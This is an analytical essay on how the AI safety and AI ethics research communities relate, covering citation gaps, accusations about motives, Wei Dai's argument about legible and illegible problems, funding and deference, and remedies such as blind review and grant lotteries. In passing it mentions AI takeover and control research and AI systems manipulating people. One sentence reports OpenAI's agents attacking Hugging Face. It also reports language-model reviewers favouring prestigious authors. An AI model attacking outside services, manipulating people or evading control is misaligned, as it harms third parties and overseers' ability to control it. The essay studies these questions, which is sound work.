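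Public attention to AI ethics seems to have grown too. After extinction risk became news in spring 2023, people searched Google more often for algorithmic bias and for most of the leading AI ethics organisations. Several prominent critics of extinction talk gained Twitter followers faster than before, perhaps because journalists wanted someone to give the other side. But ChatGPT had made people more curious about almost everything to do with AI, and that general rise could hide some attention lost to extinction risk.

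Swoboda and colleagues point out that politicians kept acting on present harms. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud and job losses. In 2024 California's governor signed bills against deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, a bill aimed at catastrophic risks. Britain's summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 fits the distraction claim better, since three of its four discussions of risk dealt with subjects related to extinction. The organisers said that existing international and national processes were better suited to addressing bias and misinformation. The summit counts as a loss for AI ethics only if Britain might otherwise have held one about present harms.

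Silva finds a similar emphasis in the policies where AI companies promise extra safeguards once a model becomes dangerous enough. In most of these policies, except Nvidia's and Cohere's, the risks that trigger safeguards include weapons, hacking and loss of control but not discrimination. Companies may deal with discrimination under other policies, so the omission doesn't show that they ignore it.

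The best figures on research come from the same study, which used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences by their titles and abstracts. Between 2020 and 2025, safety papers increased from 34 to 1,282, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of the total. Ethics papers also increased, from 318 to 1,213, or from 4.6% to 6.0%, so safety's gain in share came mostly from other subjects, although Silva describes safety as overshadowing ethics. However, at the conferences on machine learning and language, where nearly all the safety papers appeared, the ethics share had fallen to 4.2% by 2025, which is consistent with some crowding out.

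Even that fall would be weak evidence about talk of extinction, because nearly three quarters of the safety papers were about understanding what happens inside models, attacking them to find weaknesses, or training them to behave as intended. Only 28 of the 2,182 confirmed safety papers were mainly about scheming, keeping control of AI systems, dangerous capabilities or biological risks. Researchers publish much of their work on these subjects outside conferences, so the full count is higher, but most of the growth at these conferences was not in research on how AI might kill everyone.

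### Two fields that seldom meet

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined how often the two fields refer to each other. They compared 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers, some of them from leading laboratories. They found that 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never mention the other field. Most of the rest mention it only in passing. A language model, whose judgements they partly checked by hand, picked out 163 papers that did more:

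| How the paper treats the other field | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects its way of framing the problem | 26 | 6 |
| Places its concerns alongside the paper's own | 24 | 48 |
| Works on a shared problem | 21 | 38 |

These counts are rough, because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's ratings at first matched the model's only moderately. They changed some of their ratings after reading the model's explanations, which may have inflated the final agreement. Still, fewer than one paper in a hundred attacks the other field. Fights on social media, which the study didn't cover, may give a misleading impression of how researchers spend their time.

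Researchers in the two fields also seldom write papers together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied 6,442 papers and found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one community. They conclude that the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual. Their figures also allow a milder reading, since 51% of authors with at least two papers had published work with keywords from both fields. They also stress that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors linking the fields. But when they shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, the figure was still 53%, so most of this concentration is probably normal for a network of co-authors.

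Some of the missing citations are harmless, since a paper on the inner workings of a language model has no need to cite one on facial recognition. But the two fields share several problems, including how to explain a model's answers, audit the model and teach it what people value. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present harms can make existential risks worse. Silva gives an example of what researchers may overlook because the fields are separate. Several papers found that methods for making AI systems less toxic harmed speakers of African American English. The harm came from methods meant to make AI safer, but the papers presented it as an ethics problem, so a safety researcher who reads only her own field's work could miss it.

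Group loyalty could produce this separation, because a citation can signal affiliation. An ethics researcher who borrows a method from AI safety may fear that colleagues who accept Gebru and Torres's history will think she shares the movement's beliefs. A safety researcher who describes his problem as one of fairness may fear looking as if he doesn't take extinction seriously. Each can avoid the suspicion by citing someone else, even if they don't think the other field is worthless.

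As in Loury's argument, people who keep quiet leave the subject to those with less to lose, such as open critics of AI safety, who needn't worry about being mistaken for members of the field. A safety researcher who read only the ethics papers that engaged closely with her field would find 26 rejections and 21 attempts at joint work, and might reasonably conclude that ethics researchers were mostly hostile.

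Some first-hand evidence indicates that students feel pressure to fit in, though it concerns AI research in general. In *Abstracted Away*, three graduate students, Raman, Gallegos and Srivathsa (2026), describe feeling like outsiders in their research communities. One course assignment required them to delete unusual medical records as noise, even though they belonged to the groups whose records they were deleting. They assumed their unease came from inexperience and carried on. An account by three people who chose to write about alienation can't show how common it is, but it suggests how a student might drop a question without being told to.

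Some of the separation comes from differences in training rather than loyalty. About 94% of the safety papers in Silva's study relied on automated measurements and 1% on data from human participants, compared with 69% and 10% of the ethics papers. Someone who runs benchmarks is not an obvious co-author for someone who runs interviews. To find out how much loyalty adds, an investigator could write the same abstract in each field's vocabulary and ask members of both fields which version they would read, cite or fund.

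### What each side says about the other's motives

Both sides also explain their opponents' priorities by self-interest. Most of these accusations are testable, at least in principle:

| Accusation | Observation that would support it | Bearing on whether the risk is real |
|---|---|---|
| Worried researchers want to seem important | They give higher estimates under their own names than anonymously | Their estimates deserve less weight, but their arguments don't |
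| Sceptics protect their careers or products | The same people become more worried after leaving the industry | Their reassurances deserve less weight |
| Critics of extinction talk guard their own field | They object most when both fields want the same money | None |
| Companies advertise their power | Warnings cluster around launches and fundraising, and outsiders can't reproduce the abilities claimed | Claims that only the company can check deserve less weight |
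| Companies want rules that favour them | They support rules that burden rivals and oppose those that burden themselves | None, though it is a reason to examine the rules |

None of these observations could show whether AI will cause extinction. Motives matter mainly when listeners have to take someone's word for something, as the official does in Morris's model, and not when anyone can repeat the experiment behind a claim.

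The accusation that critics are guarding their field is especially hard to test, because critics who honestly disagreed would raise the same objections. Someone who believes that biased systems are ruining lives now would oppose moving money away from that problem even if her own job were safe. Researchers who fear extinction would likewise object to moving money away from preventing it.

The Wire suggests that the people who build AI and profit from it lead the warnings about extinction because this takes far less sacrifice than dealing with the harms they already cause. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that such warnings are good for business. They find no evidence that talk of extinction caused the surge in investment, and consider ChatGPT a simpler explanation. They also note that tobacco and energy companies played down the dangers of their products. In a 2024 complaint they cite, whistleblowers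 accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop staff from warning regulators, which would make little sense if the company wanted to advertise danger.

The comparison with tobacco is imperfect, because a warning that a product is dangerously capable also implies that it is capable. One of the paper's authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk, so readers who discount companies' claims for self-interest should consider doing the same with the paper's claims. But business interests vary. Nick Clegg, then an executive at Meta, wanted attention to stay on AI's current problems, and one of Richards's co-authors is a vice president at Google.

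In June 2025 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thought AI so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Anthropic denied that Amodei had ever claimed this and said he wanted transparency rules for every developer, including Anthropic. In October David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused the company of regulatory capture, saying it used fear to get rules written in its own favour and that this was harming start-ups. Amodei replied that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers and that SB 53, a California law the company had supported, exempted businesses with annual revenue below $500 million.

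The exemption is a relevant answer because the cost of complying with a rule often depends little on a company's size. If compliance costs $5 million a year, a company with $5 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of its revenue on it, while one with $50 million spends 10%. Without an exemption, even a well-meant rule could protect the largest companies.

Amodei's answer doesn't address every version of the charge. In November Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of scaring people so that governments would regulate openly released models out of existence. A law that exempts small companies can still make open release harder. LeCun and Huang both had interests of their own, since Meta had released such models and Huang sells chips to AI developers.

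Anthropic's promise in September 2026 to admit outside evaluators is some evidence against regulatory capture, because the company accepted the burden before any law imposed it on rivals. The evidence would be stronger if the evaluators could publish findings that reduced the company's sales. Even proof of capture would not settle whether the danger is real, since a company can exploit a real risk as easily as an imaginary one.

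## Which questions do AI safety researchers leave alone?

Some criticism of AI safety for neglecting questions comes from inside the field. In November 2025 Wei Dai, who had earlier described morality as a status game, argued in the LessWrong post *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* that researchers may be making a catastrophe more likely by solving the problems everyone can see.

### Solving the visible problems first

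Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can readily see and understand it, such as a chatbot that will help anyone who asks to build a biological weapon. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot. His argument has five steps:

1. Leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI system, or let others deploy one, while a problem they can see looks unsolved.
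2. Solving such a problem therefore brings deployment nearer.
3. Researchers then have less time for the problems that leaders can't see, which won't hold up deployment.
4. Researchers and funders tend to miss the same problems that leaders miss, so few people work on them.
5. People who want to prevent a catastrophe should therefore work on illegible problems, and above all make them legible, since leaders will then wait for a solution.

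Dai prioritizes explaining an illegible problem over solving it because a company is unlikely to adopt a solution to a problem it doesn't know it has. He had long wanted more philosophers to work on AI, and the idea came to him after he wondered why he nevertheless felt bad that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic.

An example with invented numbers shows what the argument depends on. Suppose a powerful system will be ready in 2032 and has two problems. Its makers can see the first, which researchers will solve in 2036, but not the second, which researchers will solve in 2038. While the system is in use, each unsolved problem makes it equally dangerous. Extra researchers could solve the visible problem by 2032, or someone could convince the leaders that the hidden one exists. The table gives the number of dangerous years, counting a year twice if both problems are unsolved.

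| | Leaders wait for problems they can see | Leaders deploy in 2032 anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody does anything extra | 2 | 10 |
| Extra researchers solve the visible problem | 6 | 6 |
| Someone shows leaders the hidden problem | 0 | 10 |

If leaders wait, the extra researchers add four dangerous years, as Dai fears. If leaders deploy anyway, the same researchers prevent four dangerous years, and explaining the hidden problem prevents none. With these numbers, solving the visible problem does more good than harm if leaders are more likely to deploy anyway than to wait.

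Several commenters thought leaders would deploy AI even when they could see unsolved problems. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's company xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". Dai replied that his argument would still apply to whichever problems do hold up deployment. If there are few such problems, though, then few kinds of safety work do harm. In 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents attacked Hugging Face, which is some evidence that leaders react to problems they can see. But the pause lasted two weeks, and Dai's argument is about leaders who wait until somebody has solved the problem.

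The visible problems may also be the important ones. If the visible problem in the example were twice as dangerous as the hidden one, solving it would be worthwhile unless the chance that leaders would wait was above two thirds. A related objection is that problems often become legible because researchers have learned to demonstrate them in experiments, which is also when progress on them becomes easiest. Dai's comparison assumes that legible and illegible problems are equally tractable, which may rarely be true in practice.

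Dai attributes a third objection to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. It concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers. Developing this method helps with a legible problem, getting today's models to behave, but it may also build the knowledge and skills researchers need for a less legible one, controlling systems whose work people can no longer judge. Dai questions how much progress on the second problem depends on work on the first, and asks whether there are even less legible problems that would be safer to work on. One commenter thought the method had made the less legible problems worse.

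Another commenter thought many researchers already reasoned like Dai, and cited a 2023 talk by Buck Shlegeris, who studies how to control AI systems that might be untrustworthy. If so, Dai and these researchers mainly disagree about which problems leaders will have noticed by the time it matters. People who experiment on current models expect the dangers to become obvious as AI improves, while Dai doubts that philosophical problems will.

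### Dai's examples

Dai left examples of illegible problems out of his first post because he expected readers to dismiss them. He gave a list a few days later in *Problems I’ve Tried to Legibilize*. Besides his worry that AI will amplify the results of human status games, it includes these:

- Control over space colonies or vast virtual worlds could corrupt people's values, or reveal that their values were never good.
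- AI systems could manipulate people, even without anyone intending it.
- If AI makes coordination much easier, large organisations could gain an increasing advantage over small ones, which would concentrate wealth and power.
- Because AI could go wrong in many separate ways, a short pause in its development may be worth surprisingly little compared with a long one.
- AI systems may be worse at philosophy than at other things, which matters if people come to rely on their advice.

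Dai felt somewhat hopeless about explaining all of this to the people who matter. He suggested that it might be more effective to persuade them that there are probably important problems they can't see, so that they don't go ahead just because they see none.

A commenter who had asked for examples said he would welcome a list of neglected problems, but suspected that many of them would be neglected for good reason. He also asked why most of them couldn't wait until someone had built a very capable AI that people could still correct. Dai referred him to the worry about morality. The commenter then conceded that people who can correct a system might also replace its right answers with wrong ones.

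Dai's theory predicts that funders and colleagues will fail to see why an illegible problem matters, but they would react the same way to a problem that doesn't matter, so their reaction doesn't show which kind of problem it is. One reader, who said he was giving up a lot of income to work on illegible problems, asked how anyone could tell the useful researchers from those wasting their time.

### Hard to see or embarrassing to be seen with?

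A problem can be easy to understand and still have low status. When David Krueger told his labmates in Montreal that superhuman AI would eat the earth, they understood him but looked at him as if he were crazy. By contrast, decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, attracted talented people around the research institute MIRI in 2016, though few company leaders could have explained why it might matter for AI.

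One of Dai's commenters distinguished four kinds of illegible problem: those that affect only future systems, those that require a long chain of unfamiliar reasoning, those that conflict with a mistaken assumption about current systems, and those that are emotionally or politically inconvenient. The last kind isn't really illegible, because people can understand a problem they find inconvenient. Another commenter thought leaders already understood the danger of AI and ignored it because they would lose money and power by acting on it. If so, explaining the danger more clearly wouldn't help, but a solution that let them keep more of both might.

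To separate these causes, an investigator could ask researchers to rate a problem's importance anonymously, before and after a careful explanation of it. If the ratings rose, the researchers hadn't understood the problem before. If the ratings were high from the start but nobody wanted to work on the problem openly, status or cost would be the likelier obstacle. If researchers could restate the problem accurately and still rated it low, they might disagree with Dai.

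Legibility also depends on the audience. Dai's commenters discussed gradual disempowerment, the possibility that people lose influence little by little as AI takes over their roles in the economy and government. Some experienced writers on AI risk find this danger obvious, while others think it isn't a separate problem if developers can control AI.

The way people define the field can also affect which problems they notice. On the simplest definition, AI safety includes any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that this definition conflicts with how the field's researchers and organisations think and talk. A student's work on how AI affects inequality may then fit the simple definition, yet safety researchers may not regard her as a colleague, much as Clauser faced the question of whether his work was real physics.

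### How newcomers learn what matters

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues at Princeton studied how the AI safety community develops and maintains itself, looking at web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that people interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and existential risk have merged into a single community with shared values and ways of producing knowledge.

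They begin with an imaginary computer science student who wants to use her skills ethically. She joins a student group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and follows online debates about how to do the most good. These persuade her to choose a career in AI risk. She gets a job building language models but still reads safety papers on the same forums. Nobody pressures her, but one community has introduced her to the problem, advised her on her career and shown her which research is worth reading.

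*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) calls Ahmed and colleagues' study an ethnography and highlights its findings on close networks, shared jargon and heavy reliance on trust and reputation. It also reports that they found a risk of monoculture, in which everyone thinks alike. But they chose to describe one community in detail and not to examine parallel ones in depth, so their study can't show whether AI safety is more closed than AI ethics or particle physics, where newcomers also learn from mentors what counts as a good question.

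The study appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* on AI and power. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) reports that the issue's editors argued that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what people can say in mainstream computer science publications. The study's observations could be right despite this critical stance, but a sympathetic ethnographer might have seen efficient teamwork in the same networks.

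### Deferring to Yudkowsky

A researcher who posts on LessWrong as Tsvi gives a first-hand example of prestige influencing the choice of questions. In *The problem of graceful deference* (2025), he recalls that when people asked him around 2016 why he worked on decision theory, he would explain how it might help control an AI system's values. He now wishes he had said that Eliezer Yudkowsky was working on it, that it seemed interesting and that he knew mathematics. He thinks his original explanation was also true, but it hid how much he relied on Yudkowsky's judgement.

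Tsvi believes that many people did the same. He thinks Yudkowsky's influence led the early community to put too much effort into technical research and too little into "social victory", by which he means convincing everyone not to build human-level AI. As a remedy, he proposes that people say openly when they are deferring.

Dai replied that people should not have deferred to Yudkowsky on strategy. He listed mistakes that he said had seemed obvious at the time: Yudkowsky had thought a small team could win a race to build AI while taking care over safety, had not worried enough that trying would inspire competitors, and had written so confidently that others trusted him too much. Dai argued that anyone planning a career in the field could have studied these questions first. Tsvi answered that each question was hard enough to fill a career and that a young person starting out couldn't settle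 them all. He considered Yudkowsky the best strategist the field had, but still thought deferring to him had turned out badly. Dai later accepted that part of their disagreement came from a misunderstanding.

Documents support part of Tsvi's story. In 2013 MIRI, which Yudkowsky had co-founded, decided to spend less effort on public outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of safe AI. This shows that the organisation moved towards technical work, but not that people elsewhere did so out of deference. Tsvi's memory of his own reasons is better evidence of deference, though it covers only one person and he was recalling them about nine years later.

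Other motives could have produced the same imbalance. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, told an interviewer that people in AI safety wanted the solution to be technical because they enjoyed technical work. Jamie Bernardi, another interviewee, blamed a general mistrust of governments. To find out how much Yudkowsky's prestige contributed, one could compare researchers who came to the subject through his writing with others who had hardly read him. If both groups neglected public persuasion equally, deference to him would explain little of that neglect.

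It is also unclear whether more persuasion would have helped. In 2013 most AI researchers didn't take the danger seriously, so an early campaign might have won few of them over. One participant in the thread suspected that one of the main effects of Yudkowsky's influence was to draw many young people into AI, in which case a larger campaign could have made things worse. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests that the technical community should have built a broad coalition to turn people's fear into political action before it raised the alarm. That opinion is easier to form now that AI is a mainstream political issue.

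### Money and training

AI safety also depends heavily on a small group of funders. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the foundation Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to advanced AI. Federal agencies have shown little interest in such research, so most organisations in the field turn to donors worried about advanced AI, many of whom have close ties to effective altruism. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, so the publication is a little less likely to have exaggerated the problem.

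Concentrated funding can leave a good question without support even if every funder is careful. If each of three funders independently had a 30% chance of dismissing the question, the chance that all three would dismiss it is about 3%. If they relied on the same advisers, that chance could be close to 30%.

The main training programmes get much of their money from the same circle of donors. One programme, ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), pairs people early in their careers with experienced mentors. Applications have risen about twentyfold in three years, and getting in is now almost as hard as getting into Harvard. Applicants have a reason to prefer subjects that mentors already study, so competition for places could narrow the range of questions. But it might also let the programme admit more original people, and the application figures don't show which effect is larger.

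Personal connections can narrow the field in a similar way. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing people for a new team, told Transformer that it was much easier to take on someone he already knew than to vet a stranger. But the people he knows are more likely than strangers to share his ideas about what matters.

Critics complain most often about mechanistic interpretability, a popular subject in which researchers try to work out how a neural network produces its answers by examining its internal parts. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest misguided and blamed the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. In a 2024 paper, the academics Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe more lightly attributed its appeal to students needing advisors, funders needing grant recipients, and free pizza.

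But people also had sincere reasons for choosing this subject. When Euan McLean of the research group FAR.AI asked 17 AI safety experts in 2023 and early 2024 which work would most reduce existential risk, interpretability was the most popular answer, with six in favour and two against. Evan Hubinger thought nothing else could rule out that a model was deceiving people. Two others wanted more effort to go into testing models from the outside, and one of them, Ajeya Cotra, thought there might not be time for the breakthroughs interpretability needed. Hendrycks may be right about the influence of funders, but he is interpreting other people's motives.

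In Silva's count of conference papers, most safety research was about understanding, attacking or training models, and only about 1% was mainly about dangers such as scheming, loss of control or biological weapons.

This pattern doesn't fit neatly with Dai's theory. Help with biological weapons is one of his own examples of a legible problem, yet few papers address it. But the topics of conference papers may partly reflect what reviewers can easily assess. A fairer test would compare the number of people and amount of money devoted to each problem with ratings of how easily leaders can understand it.

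### What employers allow

A researcher at an AI company has to consider whether her employer will let her publish. Transformer reported that companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind became stricter about publication from around 2022 as they turned their research into products. An anonymous former OpenAI employee said that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for anything unflattering. He said that most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look, and that people who expected to be refused permission wondered why they should start the project.

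This is direct testimony that an employer can discourage a question without forbidding it, but it comes from an anonymous source talking about a former employer. A former researcher at the same company, who may be the same person, said that claims about AI's benefits had to meet a much lower standard than claims about its dangers. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, remembered being fairly well protected from commercial pressure, though he thought this would be harder now.

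One could check such accounts by comparing what researchers study before and after they leave a company. A shift towards subjects less flattering to the company would suggest that it had constrained their choices, although some people leave because they want to change subject. Staff may also choose questions that suit the company because they can experiment on models that outsiders can't examine, which would be sensible specialisation.

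*The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, raises a similar concern about company money in AI ethics. It compares technology companies' funding of academics with the tobacco industry's, and argues that funding can influence which questions academics ask and also helps companies find academics who are already receptive. In the second case nobody has to change their mind, because academics whose questions suit a company can use its support to hire more students and publish more than their critics.

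The comparison helps explain how company money could affect AI safety, but it doesn't show how large the effect is. Academics with permanent posts can turn down a grant and keep their jobs, whereas a company's safety staff depend on the company for their salaries, computing power and permission to publish. But those staff may also influence the company's decisions in ways that an outside critic can't.

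Hendrycks's complaint goes further, because it implies that a company's enthusiasm for a research topic can influence people it doesn't employ. It may soon be possible to test this, because Google DeepMind pulled back from some of its work on mechanistic interpretability in late 2025. If researchers elsewhere quickly lost interest too, they might have been following a prestigious employer, but they might also have been persuaded by DeepMind's reasons. Prestige would be a more likely explanation if researchers who had never read those reasons left as quickly as those who had.

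### How much do safety researchers agree?

If newcomers learn from the same forums, funders and employers, the field may look more united than it is. McLean (2024), in *Big Picture AI Safety*, reported more disagreement among the 17 experts than he had expected:

| View | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| The first human-level AI will resemble today's language models | 7 | 4 |
| A misaligned AI could plausibly take over | 7 | 2 |
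| Regulation could help prevent a catastrophe | 7 | 2 |
| Campaigning for a pause in AI development is a good idea | 1 | 3 |

The rows don't add up to 17 because not every subject came up in every interview. McLean chose people partly for their diverse opinions, so he would have found more disagreement than in a random sample. But he would also have missed some disagreement, because everyone he approached already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, and nobody was available from MIRI, which several interviewees criticised.

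He asked interviewees to answer from their own understanding rather than defer to others, but they might still defer when choosing what to work on. Four thought that people in AI safety defer too much, and one of them suspected that many do so without realising it. Eight thought the community was too insular, and nine thought it relied too heavily on abstract arguments.

The critics have standing in the field and had little to gain by calling it insular. But criticising one's own community can also earn respect there, as Dai noticed about LessWrong. Since the interviews, MIRI has turned to public persuasion and AI safety groups have become much more active in policy, so at least one of the neglected routes has received more attention.

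Some interviewees raised questions that don't fit the usual story of an AI takeover. Nora Belrose put the chance of a takeover at about 1% and the chance that AI would lock in extreme inequality at about 5%. Gillian Hadfield worried that AI systems would enter banking and law without being able to learn and follow society's rules, and that people would stop trusting those institutions as a result. She thought AI researchers wrongly treated human values as a fixed list because they seldom consulted social scientists, who think people continually produce norms by dealing with each other.

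If the field neglects Hadfield's worry, illegibility is a poor explanation, because a company leader could understand the worry in a few minutes. Researchers trained in computer science may lack the skills to study it, or may think that a takeover is more urgent. They may also get less credit for studying it from colleagues who admire technical results. If the main reason is lack of skill, hiring social scientists should lead to more work on the question, but if it is lack of credit, the new hires would soon have a reason to change subject too.

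## Which remedies have been tested?

Hiring people who know how to study a question won't be enough if researchers avoid it because it earns them little credit. Journals, funders and economists have tried three other remedies: hiding authors' names from reviewers, awarding some grants by lottery, and telling people what their peers privately think. Each has had some success, though not always at getting people to take up neglected questions.

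### Hiding authors' names

Reviewers can't favour a paper because its author is famous if they don't know who wrote it. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin tested how much hiding authors' identities matters at a computer science conference (*Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, 2017). They randomly divided the reviewers into two groups, let only one group see authors' names and affiliations, and assigned each of the 500 papers to two reviewers from each group.

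Suppose a paper by little-known authors has a 30% chance of a favourable recommendation from a reviewer who can see their names. The trial's estimates imply that a paper with the same scores from the blind reviewers would have a 41% chance with a famous author, 40% with an author at a top university, and 47% with an author at a top company.

These figures may exaggerate the effect of the names. Two blind reviewers' scores for the same paper had a correlation of only 0.38, so they are a rough measure of its quality. If famous authors tend to write better papers, the blind scores would capture only part of the difference in quality, and the rest would look like an effect of fame even if the names had influenced nobody. The trial also ended before the reviewers discussed the papers, so it doesn't show how many final decisions would have changed.

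The journal *Functional Ecology* began a three-year trial of blind review in 2019. Fox and colleagues' *Double-blind peer review affects reviewer ratings and editor decisions* reports that the journal randomly assigned submissions to ordinary review or to blind review, for which it left out the title page. The British Ecological Society's *Double-anonymous peer review reduces reviewer bias, finds three-year trial* states that reviewers who could see names favoured papers whose first authors lived in richer countries or countries with better English. Hiding the names reduced this advantage but made no difference to how men and women fared. The trial is stronger evidence about bias by country than by fame, although reviewers may treat a rich country as a sign of a good university.

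Blind reviewers can't take an author's record into account or easily spot a conflict of interest. *Functional Ecology* found more reviewers when it hid authors' names, according to The Publication Plan's *Double blinding in peer review* (2024), although editors had worried that people would be less willing to review. Blind reviewers at the computer science conference also volunteered for more papers, about 25 each compared with 20 for reviewers who could see the names.

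Authors can get round blinding by posting a paper online before they submit it. In *Bias at the Borderline*, Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026) studied ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference that hides authors' names but allows such preprints. They compared borderline papers that had received the same reviewer scores. When a preprint had revealed the authors, the officials who make the final decision accepted papers without an author from a top-25 institution 3.4 percentage points less often than papers with one. Without a preprint, the gap was 0.2 points.

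Ibrahim and colleagues also checked whether the officials held outsiders to a higher standard. If so, outsiders' papers should later do better than other papers with the same scores and the same decision. Citations and four other measures showed no such pattern. The officials may therefore have been using institutions as a fairly accurate guide to quality, though double-blind review is supposed to prevent this.

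Blinding doesn't remove the influence of a topic's prestige, because reviewers have to know what a paper is about to judge it. In the 2017 trial, both groups of reviewers could read the titles and abstracts. A blinded reviewer of Clauser's plan to test Bell's theorem wouldn't have known that a little-known young physicist had written it, but could still have thought that hidden variables weren't real physics.

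Blinding might even make it harder to raise an unfashionable question, because an eminent person's name can protect it. A letter from Eugene Wigner helped Fry get money for his Bell experiment, and critics of geoengineering could have dismissed Crutzen's essay more easily if it had been anonymous. In the experiment by Huber and colleagues, a Nobel laureate's name made reviewers much less likely to recommend rejection. That bias is unfair to unknown authors, but it would help a neglected question raised by a laureate.

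### When the reviewer is a language model

Reviewers increasingly use language models to assess papers, and some conferences have given them official AI tools. These models are easier to experiment on than people, because a model can rate the same paper under many different author names with no record of having seen it before.

Most of these experiments find that prestige helps. In *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025), three of four models gave economics papers higher ratings when they carried well-known authors' names. *Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 252 machine-learning papers, and all nine tended to favour highly ranked universities. But the university usually made no difference to the rating. When GPT-4o Mini rated accepted papers, the higher-ranked university got the better rating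 in 15% of comparisons and the worse rating in 6%, and the rest were ties.

A poor reputation may matter more than a good one. In *When AI reviews science* (2026), telling a model that a paper came from a "world-leading lab" raised the paper's score by 0.25 points on average, while saying it came from a "lesser-known institution" lowered the score by 0.72.

Newer models show the same tendency. In *Who Pays for Open Review?*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 600 ICLR submissions to five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They described the author either as a less established researcher or as a well-known one with more than 100,000 citations. Four of the five models gave higher ratings when the author was described as well known, by an average of 0.2 to 0.6 points on a ten-point scale. GPT-5.6 Sol was the exception, so the bias isn't inevitable.

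Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, found no effect of authors' institutions on the scores that two openly released models gave. Qwen2.5-VL's average score was 7.44 for papers from prestigious institutions and 7.38 for the same papers from obscure ones. This is only weak evidence of good judgement, because the models barely distinguished strong papers from weak ones. When they read papers without the figures, they gave average scores of 7.0 to 7.2 both to papers that human reviewers had clearly rejected and to papers that human reviewers had clearly accepted. The models also found only 12% of the errors that Alharbi had planted.

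An editor can hide names from a model more reliably than from a person, because the model receives only the text it is given, but it may still recognise the work. Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prestige over merit*, found that GPT-4o Mini could identify who wrote six out of ten papers with the names removed, so they had to reword the titles and abstracts to prevent this. They then found that the model, acting as editor, scored the same papers about 1% lower when they appeared to come from a less prestigious university.

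These experiments changed the author and kept the paper the same, so they can't show whether models also favour fashionable subjects. If they do, and many journals use the same few models, a paper on an unfashionable subject could meet the same objection everywhere, whereas human reviewers at least differ in their tastes. To test for this preference, an investigator could ask models to rate pairs of proposals with the same methods and equally strong reasoning, one on a popular question and one on a neglected one.

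### Drawing lots for grants

Grant reviewers decide which research gets funded, so changing how funders choose could affect which questions get attention. In a partial lottery, experts reject the weak applications and the funder draws lots among the rest. Suppose a funder receives 100 applications, 60 are good enough, and there is money for 20. The application a panel ranks fortieth would get nothing if the funder followed the ranking, but in a draw among the 60 it would have a one-in-three chance, the same as the panel's favourite. A lottery might therefore encourage people to apply with unusual ideas that experts find sound but unexciting.

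The British Academy, which funds research in the humanities and social sciences, introduced a partial lottery in 2022 for grants of up to £10,000. *‘Promising’ results from first year of innovative grant awarding trial* (British Academy, 2023) reports early signs that winners were more ethnically diverse and came from a wider range of institutions. *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (Times Higher Education, 2025) reports that many more scholars from ethnic minorities were applying and winning, and that rejected applicants accepted the outcome more readily.

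These results don't show that the earlier panels were biased. Suppose one applicant in five wins, whatever their ethnicity. If the number of ethnic-minority applicants rises from 100 to 200, the number of winners among them rises from 20 to 40, even though each applicant's chances haven't changed. The lottery would still have done some good by encouraging people to apply. But the comparison is with earlier years, and other things may have changed since then, such as how widely people knew about the scheme. The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended* says that the independent academics Adrian Barnett and Philip Clarke are helping to analyse the results.

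The published results show who applied and who won, but not whether their topics became more varied. A more diverse group of researchers may ask different questions, but they may also choose questions they expect the assessors to respect.

New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a lottery since 2013 to award its Explorer Grants, which support unconventional health research. Liu and colleagues (2020) surveyed the applicants, but only 39% of those invited took part. Of the 126 who replied, 63% thought a lottery was acceptable for these grants, and 40% supported one for other kinds. People who had won were more likely to approve. Most said the lottery hadn't changed how much time they spent on their application. The survey doesn't show whether the lottery leads applicants to propose different research.

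The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots only to break ties, according to SmartyGrants' *Grants go random to beat bias*. Its lottery affects fewer awards than the British Academy's, and a proposal on a question the panel dislikes would rarely rank high enough to be in a tie.

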